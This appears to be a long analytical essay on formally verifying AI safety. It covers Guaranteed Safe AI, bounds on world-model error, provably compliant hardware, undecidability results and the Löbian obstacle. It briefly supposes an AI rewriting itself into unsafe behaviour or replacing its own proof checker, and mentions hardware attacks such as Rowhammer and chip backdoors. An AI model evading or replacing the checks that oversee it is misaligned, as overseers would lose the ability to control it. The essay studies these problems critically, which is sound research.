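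The second premise is much harder, because it covers every image the camera might produce in any weather. Results about the weights of neural networks are relevant to it, but Păsăreanu and colleagues judged a formal check infeasible for the system they studied, an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. Instead, they used the controller and the aircraft's movements to compute the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, meaning the one that rules out no more networks than it must. A monitor can then check the network's estimates against this assumption during operation. The monitor usually has no access to the aircraft's true position, since the network would be unnecessary if the position were available. It therefore has to reject any series of estimates that might lead to an error, which makes it stricter than a monitor with access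 to the position.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, replaced the second premise with measured error rates. A taxiing network of this kind estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of images taken in bright light but only 53.87% of those taken in the dark. They therefore modelled the two conditions separately and derived rules that bound the whole system's probability of leaving the centreline, even when nobody knows in advance how light and dark will alternate. The method works for a network of any size. But it relies on experts to supply images that represent each condition, and Dalrymple and colleagues criticize ordinary testing for the same assumption.

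### When the world model is wrong

The proof about the lorry assumes that braking takes 5 metres per second off the speed every second. On ice it may take off less, and the car can then crash although the theorem about the model is correct. Critics have made this the main objection to GS AI as applied to physical machines. Dalrymple and colleagues answer partly with a formula that allows for errors in the model. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and that a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps. The policy then meets it in the real world with probability at least

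(1 − e)ⁿ.

Each step multiplies the probability that the model has been right so far by at least 1 − e. For a million steps, which is nearly 12 days of driving at one step per second, the results are:

| Chance of a model error per step | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 0.37 |
| 1 in a billion | about 0.999 |

The true probability of safety may be higher, since many errors in a model do no damage. But the multiplication is valid only if e is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If e bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could all fall on different journeys, and we can conclude only that the probability of safety is at least 1 − n × e. This lower bound is still 0.999 in the second row, but it is 0 in the first row, which is no guarantee.

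Someone also has to find out what e is. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that the model errs in fewer than one step in a billion would take about three billion consecutive steps without an error. At one step per second, that is 95 years of driving in conditions that match those in which the car will be used. A proof about the car's behaviour therefore still depends on evidence about the world, but the evidence has to support the world model rather than the AI, and people can at least inspect and reuse the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early work on learned models whose error can be measured, and proposes that AI agents keep refining such models as they operate.

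The paper also suggests limiting how long each guarantee has to last. With e at one in a million, a thousand steps are safe with probability 0.999, and the verifier can then decide whether to approve another thousand. If it simply renews the approval a thousand times, the probability that every step is safe falls back to 0.37. The method lowers the risk only if the monitors detect before the next approval that the model has gone wrong, and if the backup system can then bring the car to a safe state.

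### What the proposal leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues include level 7 specifications in their ranking but offer no way to write one. Ammann confirms in the reply to critics that GS AI does not aim to specify human preferences in full. A specification would usually define the states a system must not enter in a particular setting, with separate requirements for performance. Ammann also denies that GS AI provides "100% safety" or solves the problem of giving an advanced AI the right goals. Ammann thinks it suits scientifically well-understood, non-chaotic domains, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

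Goldhaber is a little more hopeful about chatbots, adding only "not yet" in the podcast. He expects developers to start with infrastructure and software, then extend world models to other areas as AI makes them easier to build. Both he and Ammann would keep tests as a further layer of protection.

The proposal can also be useful without succeeding as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that verified sensors, remote off-switches and chips that work only in permitted places may be feasible even if the most ambitious versions of GS AI are not. The specification for such a chip mentions a location and a signal, so writing it does not require a definition of harm.

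## Proposals to prove physical machines safe

Tegmark and Omohundro call a chip that works only in permitted places an example of provably compliant hardware. They want to build such hardware into AI chips, drones, weapons and laboratory equipment, so that even a hostile superintelligence could not misuse them. Their standard is stricter than a low probability of failure. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months after their paper appeared, Tegmark (2023) said he meant that the harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics", rather than proof in the sense of persuading a judge.

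### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

The plan extends proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets some specification, and the computer that receives it can check the proof before running it. Early specifications were modest, such as a rule that the program never treats a piece of text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much stronger properties, and they want physical devices to require such proofs too. Their term "provable contract" means secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action complies with a formal rule. An aircraft's contract could forbid it to fly into buildings. A regulator could also send each approved AI chip a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, and shut the chip down by stopping the supply.

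All this depends on hardware that enforces the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A valid proof about other software on that machine may rely on the false assumption that memory keeps its contents. To address this, the 2023 plan would first prove from physics that simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, meet their specifications. The proof for a larger machine would then use the theorems about its parts, as in assume-guarantee reasoning.

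Most of the AI systems that run on this hardware would be ordinary code with a proof, because the workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. A network would learn the task, and another AI would extract what it had learned and write the code and proof. In a toy case from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, an automatic procedure turned the network into a Python program, and Dafny proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. That proof relied on an already known definition of correct addition, but nobody has a comparable specification for good conversation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best.

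### Is it the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their approach is probably the only way to keep control of very capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. It states that if a statement holds in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from them. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

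The inference works for a computer that the axioms describe completely. Such a computer has finitely many states, so we could in principle follow it through all the states it can reach. We would either find a violation or have a proof that there is none, though the proof might be far too long to write down.

The inference fails when the axioms leave something open. Suppose they describe a safe with a three-digit combination but don't specify the digits. Nobody can prove from these axioms that 000 won't open the safe, because they also fit a safe whose combination is 000. Yet if the safe in the office has the combination 583, 000 won't open it. The lack of a proof shows that the description is incomplete, but the safe may have no flaw. Gödel's sentence G is similar, since PA's axioms also fit structures in which G is false. Any description of a physical machine leaves a great deal open, so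 the completeness theorem does not show that a machine without a safety proof is unsafe. The more practical point, that clever attackers tend to find flaws in unverified systems, doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Two claims about a DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA from a given sequence of letters. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists who use an AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make it. They propose blocking the attack at every stage, including synthesis, where "DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety".

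Calling a synthesizer provably safe could mean that it can prove, for any sequence a customer submits, that the sequence is harmless. It could also mean, more narrowly, that the synthesizer provably refuses to make certain listed pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues make both claims. They list synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets, and one of their longer examples is an AI that verifies, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound.

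The strong claim requires a definition of harm and a model of how molecules cause disease. The specification covers anything somebody could use to make a pathogen or a poison, so the model also has to include what people might do with the DNA afterwards. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Writing the specification would be hard even with a perfect understanding of biology. Hatfield-Dodds suggests trying to write one for a laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes but not the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on keeping DNA synthesis safe.

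The narrow claim needs hardly any biology. In replies to critics in 2024, Omohundro described a machine that would work roughly like this:

1. A laboratory sends its sequence to a regulator or a review committee, which adds a digital signature if it approves.
2. A secure chip inside the synthesizer checks the signature.
3. The chip starts the pumps only if the signature is valid.
4. If sensors detect tampering, the chip erases its cryptographic keys and the machine stops working.

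The theorem would state that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence, and would not mention disease. Verifying the program that checks signatures looks feasible, since it would be a much smaller job than verifying seL4. The hard part is proving that nobody can bypass the program. The 2023 paper lists two unsolved problems: a general theory of compliant hardware, and a proof that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. A device might monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, but someone would have to show that no attack could evade all of these checks.

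Erasing the keys protects secrets better than it prevents synthesis, because the pumps would work just as well with a different controller. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore suggest adding fuses that permanently disable parts of a device. They accept that an attacker could then disable machines by setting off the sensors on purpose. Omohundro also acknowledges that the usual signature methods depend on unproved assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard.

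Even a perfect machine of this kind might not stop the terrorists in the example. They use AI to design their virus, so it may not be on anyone's list, and the committee would have to recognise the danger before refusing to sign. The machine guarantees only that somebody's judgement decides what it makes. That would still be an improvement, because anyone can buy a synthesizer without such controls for a few thousand dollars, according to Omohundro.

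### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of these proposals in 2024. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical objects, a point Fetzer had made in a more general form in 1988. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

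Omohundro replied that engineers already build millions of reliable bridges by following precise rules, and that a system like Lean could certify that a design follows them. Another commenter objected that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said formal models must therefore cover attacks as well as ordinary use.

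He also cited the ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and hopeless at the level of basic physics. Omohundro answered that designers cannot prevent physical failures in general, but can put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage. This is a sensible aim, but it gives up the claim that harm would be physically impossible. Dickson's first objection therefore succeeds against the 2023 wording, but not against a proof that states its physical assumptions and a bound on how often they fail.

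Dickson's second and third objections are that the worst threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could collect the initial data a model would need. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

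One commenter complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the one its advocates had made, since a synthesizer that refuses listed pathogens does not require simulating bodies. This is only partly right, because the strong claim appears in both papers. Dickson's objections to that claim are convincing, but they do not affect the narrow one. Narrow claims, however, give less support to the idea that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Goldhaber and Omohundro published a list of projects in 2024, also titled *Provably Safe AI*. A commenter on it argued that correctly implemented voting systems and prediction markets would not stop AI-designed bioweapons, and so could not replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro replied that these were first steps, without which the more ambitious projects would be impossible.

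Omohundro also denied that proving something about a physical system requires simulating it. For example, a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k has energy ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed and x is its displacement from its resting point. This energy never changes. If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, then ½ × 200 × x² is at most 1, so the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. We can prove this without knowing where the weight started, so Dickson is wrong that a guarantee always needs a detailed simulation and complete initial data. For a virus in a human body, though, nobody has found a simple quantity that gives a similar bound.

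The same approach explains why the halting problem does not worry Omohundro. Engineers do not have to verify every possible program or machine, because they can design the ones they use so that proofs are easy to find. This answer works well for a lock or a signature checker, but much less well when the danger lies outside the machine, since nobody designed human biology to be easy to verify. Another commenter found the same difficulty in pure software. Programmers can prove that their own program is secure, but to prove that it never harms someone else's server, they would need to know every undiscovered bug in that server that an ordinary-looking request might trigger.

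Dickson's fourth objection is that AI will help too late. He expected AI to speed up the proofs, but thought that only a superintelligence could transform the modelling and specification. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. But faster proofs do not answer the objection, because Dickson already expected them, and proving a synthesizer safe would still require a model of it.

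The last objection is that even if everyone can check a proof about a machine, a buyer still has to know that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden circuits. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a real attack in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. They propose protecting the factory and tracking each part after it leaves. Those measures could work, but the buyer then has to trust inspections and records as well as a proof checker.

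### Do bounds on probability help?

Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that GS AI guarantees only a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson answered that a synthesizer that makes a bioweapon 1% of the time is of little use when people are trying to misuse it. If each forbidden order has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who places 100 orders has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through.

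A bound can still be useful if it is very low or covers all the attempts together, but it must also hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. A machine that fails on one in a billion random orders may fail every time on the one order an attacker has found. Engineers can often get a rough bound on a temperature or a force from a much simpler model than an exact prediction would need. Dickson therefore goes too far when he suggests that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%, though that may be true of predicting what a virus does.

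### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but declined an invitation to co-author the GS AI paper. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time listing the threats directly and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

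Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and their argument answers anyone who rejects world models merely because they contain assumptions. But a list of threats can be explicit too, and the argument doesn't show that anyone can write a model good enough to support a guarantee.

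Proponents also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it. This does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

The most ambitious world models would be derived from the laws of physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise those laws. Omohundro and the GS AI group reply, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, that the known laws are accurate for everything in ordinary human experience. The larger difficulty is deriving a useful model from the laws. A commenter pointed out that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out in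 detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements and approximations suited to each material, and the errors in both carry over into a proof about a machine.

Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be deliberately cautious instead of exact. One example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but modeling it as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann concedes that this model has no certified limit on its error, and a safety guarantee would need one.

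In 2025, a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build cautious models that still rule out enough possibilities to be useful, and added that monitoring a system would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. The second point is mistaken because the guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and monitoring checks whether it does. Whether the first point is right depends on what is being modeled. A model of pedestrians that assumes a maximum walking speed is cautious but still lets a car move. In another comment, a critic asked what the equivalent would be for human psychology. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how far a message can change someone's mind. A model that allowed every possible reaction would be safe to rely on, but under it the AI could not send any message.

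### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* lists, among other projects, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. This is a good test because a lock is a physical device that determined people try to defeat, but it involves no biology or psychology. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against $1,000 of Goldhaber's that no such lock would exist by the end of 2026. To stay in the bet, Goldhaber needs a formally verified design that allows at least a thousand different keys, and at least three locks made from it. Lockpickers may study the design in advance, and Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and failed.

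Even for this small project, the specification is difficult to write. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped electronic device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. If the proof doesn't cover such devices, a thief could use one to open a "provably unpickable" lock without contradicting the theorem.

Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. If the deadline passes without a lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet, but that will be weak evidence that the proof is impossible if nobody has attempted the project.

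## Undecidability, self-reference and the verification of AI

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds mainly object that nobody can model the physical world well enough. A more sweeping objection is that Gödel's and Turing's theorems make safety proofs impossible even for software, where a complete model is available. Most versions of this argument rely on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

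Suppose someone claims to have a procedure S that can tell, for any program, whether it ever sends a steering command above some limit. Let x be any program and w any input for it. We can write a new program M that works as follows:

1. Run x on w, blocking any commands that x tries to send.
2. If x stops, send a steering command above the limit.

M sends the forbidden command exactly if x stops on w. We could therefore determine whether x stops on w by applying S to M. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so S cannot exist.

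The same construction works for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does. Let N be a program that runs for ever and does nothing else, and let Q be a program that differs from N in whether it has the property. Let M be a program that runs x on w and then, if x stops, runs Q. M behaves like Q if x stops and like N if it doesn't, so a procedure that decided whether M has the property would again decide whether x stops. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 lines, which a machine can check.

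Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as Hoare's division program or seL4. Programmers can also design programs to make proofs easy, as Omohundro suggested. For example, if every steering command has to pass through a routine that reduces any value above the limit to the limit, a short proof about that routine shows that no command from the program will exceed the limit, however complicated the rest of the program is.

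A checker can also return "unknown". For example, it might approve programs that use the limiting routine and return "unknown" for all others. It would never approve a program that breaks the limit, but it would fail to approve many harmless ones. Java's compiler similarly rejects a program if it cannot show that every local variable gets a value before it is used, even if the program would never go wrong in practice.

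GS AI needs only a checker of this kind. Its verifier can block any plan it fails to certify, and the definition does not require it to certify every safe plan. But Rice's theorem implies that a sound verifier that takes any program as input and always gives an answer will reject some safe programs. Whether people need the rejected programs depends on the task.

### Safety, trust and AGI as incompatible properties

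Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

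One of the problems they consider is determining whether a program always stops. Let A be an AI system for this task. In the simplest case, A always gives an answer and uses no randomness. Now take this program, called Contrary, which contains a copy of A and can reproduce its own text:

```
Contrary:
    if A(Contrary) = "always stops" then
        loop for ever
    else
        stop
```

1. If A answers "always stops", Contrary runs for ever and the answer is false. A safe system therefore never gives this answer.
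2. After any other answer, Contrary stops at once. So if A is safe, Contrary always stops.
3. People who trust A assume that it is safe, so they can prove that Contrary always stops.
4. A can never give that answer, so A is not an AGI.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish.

The theorem is correct, but its conclusion sounds alarming mainly because of the definitions. "Safe" here means never making a false claim, whether or not the system causes harm. A system could design a pathogen and still be safe, and one that answers every question with "don't know" is safe too. For the version at the 2026 FORC conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan changed "safe" to "accurate" and "AGI" to "human-level reasoning". These terms fit the mathematics better, although "human-level" is still a very strict standard,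 since a system that solved every problem people have ever solved except Contrary would not meet it.

People can prove that Contrary stops only because they may assume that A is safe. A can also prove that Contrary stops if A is safe, just as a formal system can prove that its diagonal sentence follows from its own consistency. A second AI that trusted A could certify Contrary too, but not the corresponding program built from the second AI. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people can do something no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who tried to use Gödel's theorem to show that people can.

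The verifier in a GS AI system should be accurate and trusted, so the theorem applies to it and it can't certify Contrary. But controlling a power grid doesn't require certifying Contrary. The powerful AI that proposes plans doesn't have to be accurate or trusted, so the theorem doesn't limit what it can do.

The 2025 version proved the result only for stopping and related problems, and suggested that it would extend to other behaviour. The 2026 version proves it for several kinds of behaviour, including whether a program ever enters one of a list of harmful states. The proof uses a program that enters a harmful state if A certifies it as harmless, and otherwise stops. An accurate A can't certify this program, so the program stops and is harmless. A safety gate would then block a harmless program, which is less dangerous than approving a harmful one.

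A time-limited form of the problem remains even if we consider only finite systems. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, notes that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information according to current physics, and proposes a consistent and complete theory for AI agents to reason in. However, Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of their theorem with a time limit. Their program asks A whether the program itself will stop within a set number of steps, for example a trillion. It stops if A answers no, and otherwise runs for ever. If A answered no quickly, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop within a trillion steps, but A has to run for almost that long before it can safely answer no. An exhaustive search would settle every such question in a finite world, but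 it can take as long as the process it is meant to predict.

Allowing A to be slightly wrong does not remove the limit either. Panigrahy and Sharan call A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability p, the program's true chance of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". For every calibrated A that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet A never gives an answer about it. So replacing proofs with bounds on probability, as GS AI allows, does not make a verifier complete. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

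### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws the much broader conclusion that no algorithm can verify that a truly general AI will stay safe. Gumbau Mezquita first proves a trilemma, that no verifier for a sufficiently rich class of specifications can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is sound if it certifies only safe systems, complete if it certifies every safe system, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

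The proof treats two cases. In the first, the verifier has to show that a system is safe in every finite environment, and a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot applies. It states that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Trakhtenbrot's proof uses a statement that describes a complete record of a machine's run. A finite record exists if and only if the machine stops, so a procedure that listed these statements would solve the halting problem.

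In 2025, Melo and three colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building AI only from machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search always gives an answer if the environment is fixed and finite, but replies that the search can take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Checking a billion of them a second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Faster methods exist for many problems, but under a standard assumption in computer science, no method is fast in every case.

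GS AI avoids the trilemma by giving up completeness. In Gumbau Mezquita's description of proof-carrying code, the verifier stays fast, but the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Mathematicians find Lean useful even though it, too, will never certify every true statement. The trilemma therefore doesn't rule out a sound and fast verifier, though such a verifier must be incomplete.

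The paper also proves that an unsafe system can pass any verifier that approves a system whenever it behaves correctly on a finite set of inputs, by behaving correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues make much the same one. It does not apply to a verifier that reads the program's text, because a finite proof about the text can cover infinitely many inputs, as Hoare's twelve-line proof does.

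Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-complete problems can be very hard to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check. The result is therefore compatible with having a powerful AI search for proofs and a small program check them. Young's other main claim is that any specification of a concept like "harm" is incomplete. This claim is more serious for GS AI, but it concerns a conceptual limit and does not depend on undecidability.

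### Programs that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita next considers an AI that rewrites itself, and proves that no procedure can decide in advance whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. The proof assumes that the rewriting process makes at least one safe program unsafe. The result follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program's safety status stays the same after the rewrite is a behavioural property.

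For example, suppose a radio transmitter's program picks a channel for each hour. The program is safe if it always picks a channel and never picks 100, the emergency channel. Each update raises all its choices by one, so a program that always picks channel 99 is safe now but will be unsafe after the next update. To predict whether the next update will make a safe program unsafe, we would have to find out whether the program ever picks channel 99, and no procedure can do that for every safe program.

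Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, but this doesn't follow. If a transmitter starts on channel 101 and moves up one channel with each update, we can easily prove that it will never use channel 100, even though its behaviour never stops changing. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all starting programs, but not a proof for a particular one. People make the same mistake when they infer from Rice's theorem that nobody can verify any program.

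The assumption about rewriting also fails if a sound gate allows only rewrites with a valid safety proof, because no allowed rewrite then makes a safe system unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting rewrites can take a system outside the theorem, but points out that it also rules out some self-improvement.

The paper also argues that using a second AI to supervise the first does not solve the problem, because a supervisor that can audit a general AI must be just as general and so needs its own supervisor. This is a fair objection to a supervisor that must predict the AI's behavior unaided, but it does not apply to a fixed proof checker. The harder case is an AI that tries to replace the checker.

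### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits how far a formal system can prove its own soundness. As before, let Prov[A] mean that the system F can derive the formula A. Anyone who relies on F presumably accepts "if Prov[A], then A" for every A. But by Löb's theorem, F can derive "if Prov[A], then A" only if it can derive A itself.

The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

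1. Suppose F derives "if Prov[A], then A". Add "not A" to F as an axiom and call the new system F′.
2. F′ derives "not Prov[A]".
3. If F′ were inconsistent, F could derive A by assuming "not A" and reaching a contradiction. F′ can reproduce this reasoning, so from "not Prov[A]" it derives that F′ is consistent.
4. By the second theorem, F′ is therefore inconsistent, which means that F derives A.

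A version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length. Critch (2016) proved it for reasoners with limited memory and speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to programs that can read each other's code before they play a game. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, finding such a proof would make both copies cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be true. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists if k is large enough, so the two copies cooperate.

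### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that has to approve its own successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, which they named the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a pattern of tiles.

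*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes the problem for an agent that resembles the gate in GS AI. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a proof, in a formal system T, that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. If T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its default.

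Suppose the component suggests replacing the agent with a successor that works in the same way but searches faster. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, it is.
3. The successor will therefore never do worse than its default, so the replacement is acceptable.

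To use step 2, T must prove, for every possible action, that if T proves the action is at least as good as the default, then it is. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it proves that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which is to do nothing. If some actions would be disastrous, this is false and a sound T can't prove it, so the agent can't justify the replacement.

The agent also can't avoid step 2 by working out in advance what the successor will do, because a better successor is meant to find actions the agent could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle. The obstacle is more troublesome than Rice's theorem because a verifier can usually reject odd programs like Contrary without much loss, whereas this agent rejects even an obviously safe improvement.

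Adding step 2 to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. Each day it reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button tomorrow or have a proof that a later successor will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

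The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Chains of formal systems

The simplest way around this problem is for each agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But the seventh successor uses T₀ and can't justify another replacement. Numbering the systems with ordinals like Gentzen's would let the first agent postpone choosing how many replacements to allow, but a descending sequence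 of ordinals also has to end.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising result, an endless sequence of sound systems in which each one can trust the next. This trust covers only general claims whose instances a calculation can check, such as "for every n, the AI has not destroyed the world by time n". Hilbert's 1928 argument covers claims of this form, so each system can trust the next one about them if it can prove that the next one is consistent. No system has to trust itself, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

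This escape suits prohibitions better than goals. "The AI never destroys the world" has the right form, but "somebody eventually presses the button" does not, because it claims that there is a time when the button is pressed. Fallenstein and Soares show that some goals can still be put in the right form, including a comparison of total future rewards if rewards are discounted over time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) constructs an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can justify activating the next. The construction adds a predicate for statements that an agent may assert, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a chosen level.

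Designers could also let the agent replace its checker whenever T proves that the new checker accepts only valid proofs in T, without asking the agent to justify its trust in T. This is ordinary program verification, and Löb's theorem does not prevent it. The agent could not prove that everything T proves is true, but people who trust T would not need it to. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, similarly prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the AI's learning algorithm. The replacement rule doesn't prevent procrastination, so it too works better for prohibitions than for goals.

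In the GS AI proposal, people write the proof checker and the AI does not replace it, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. It would arise if developers later let the AI approve new versions of the checker by proving that whatever those versions accept is true. People can instead approve a new checker themselves by relying on assumptions that the checker can't prove. Lean's developers did this with con-leche, whose correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent.

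### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might need only high confidence, not a proof, that its successor reasons correctly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents would lose little reliability by giving up this proof, because their proofs about the environment depend on assumed probabilities anyway.

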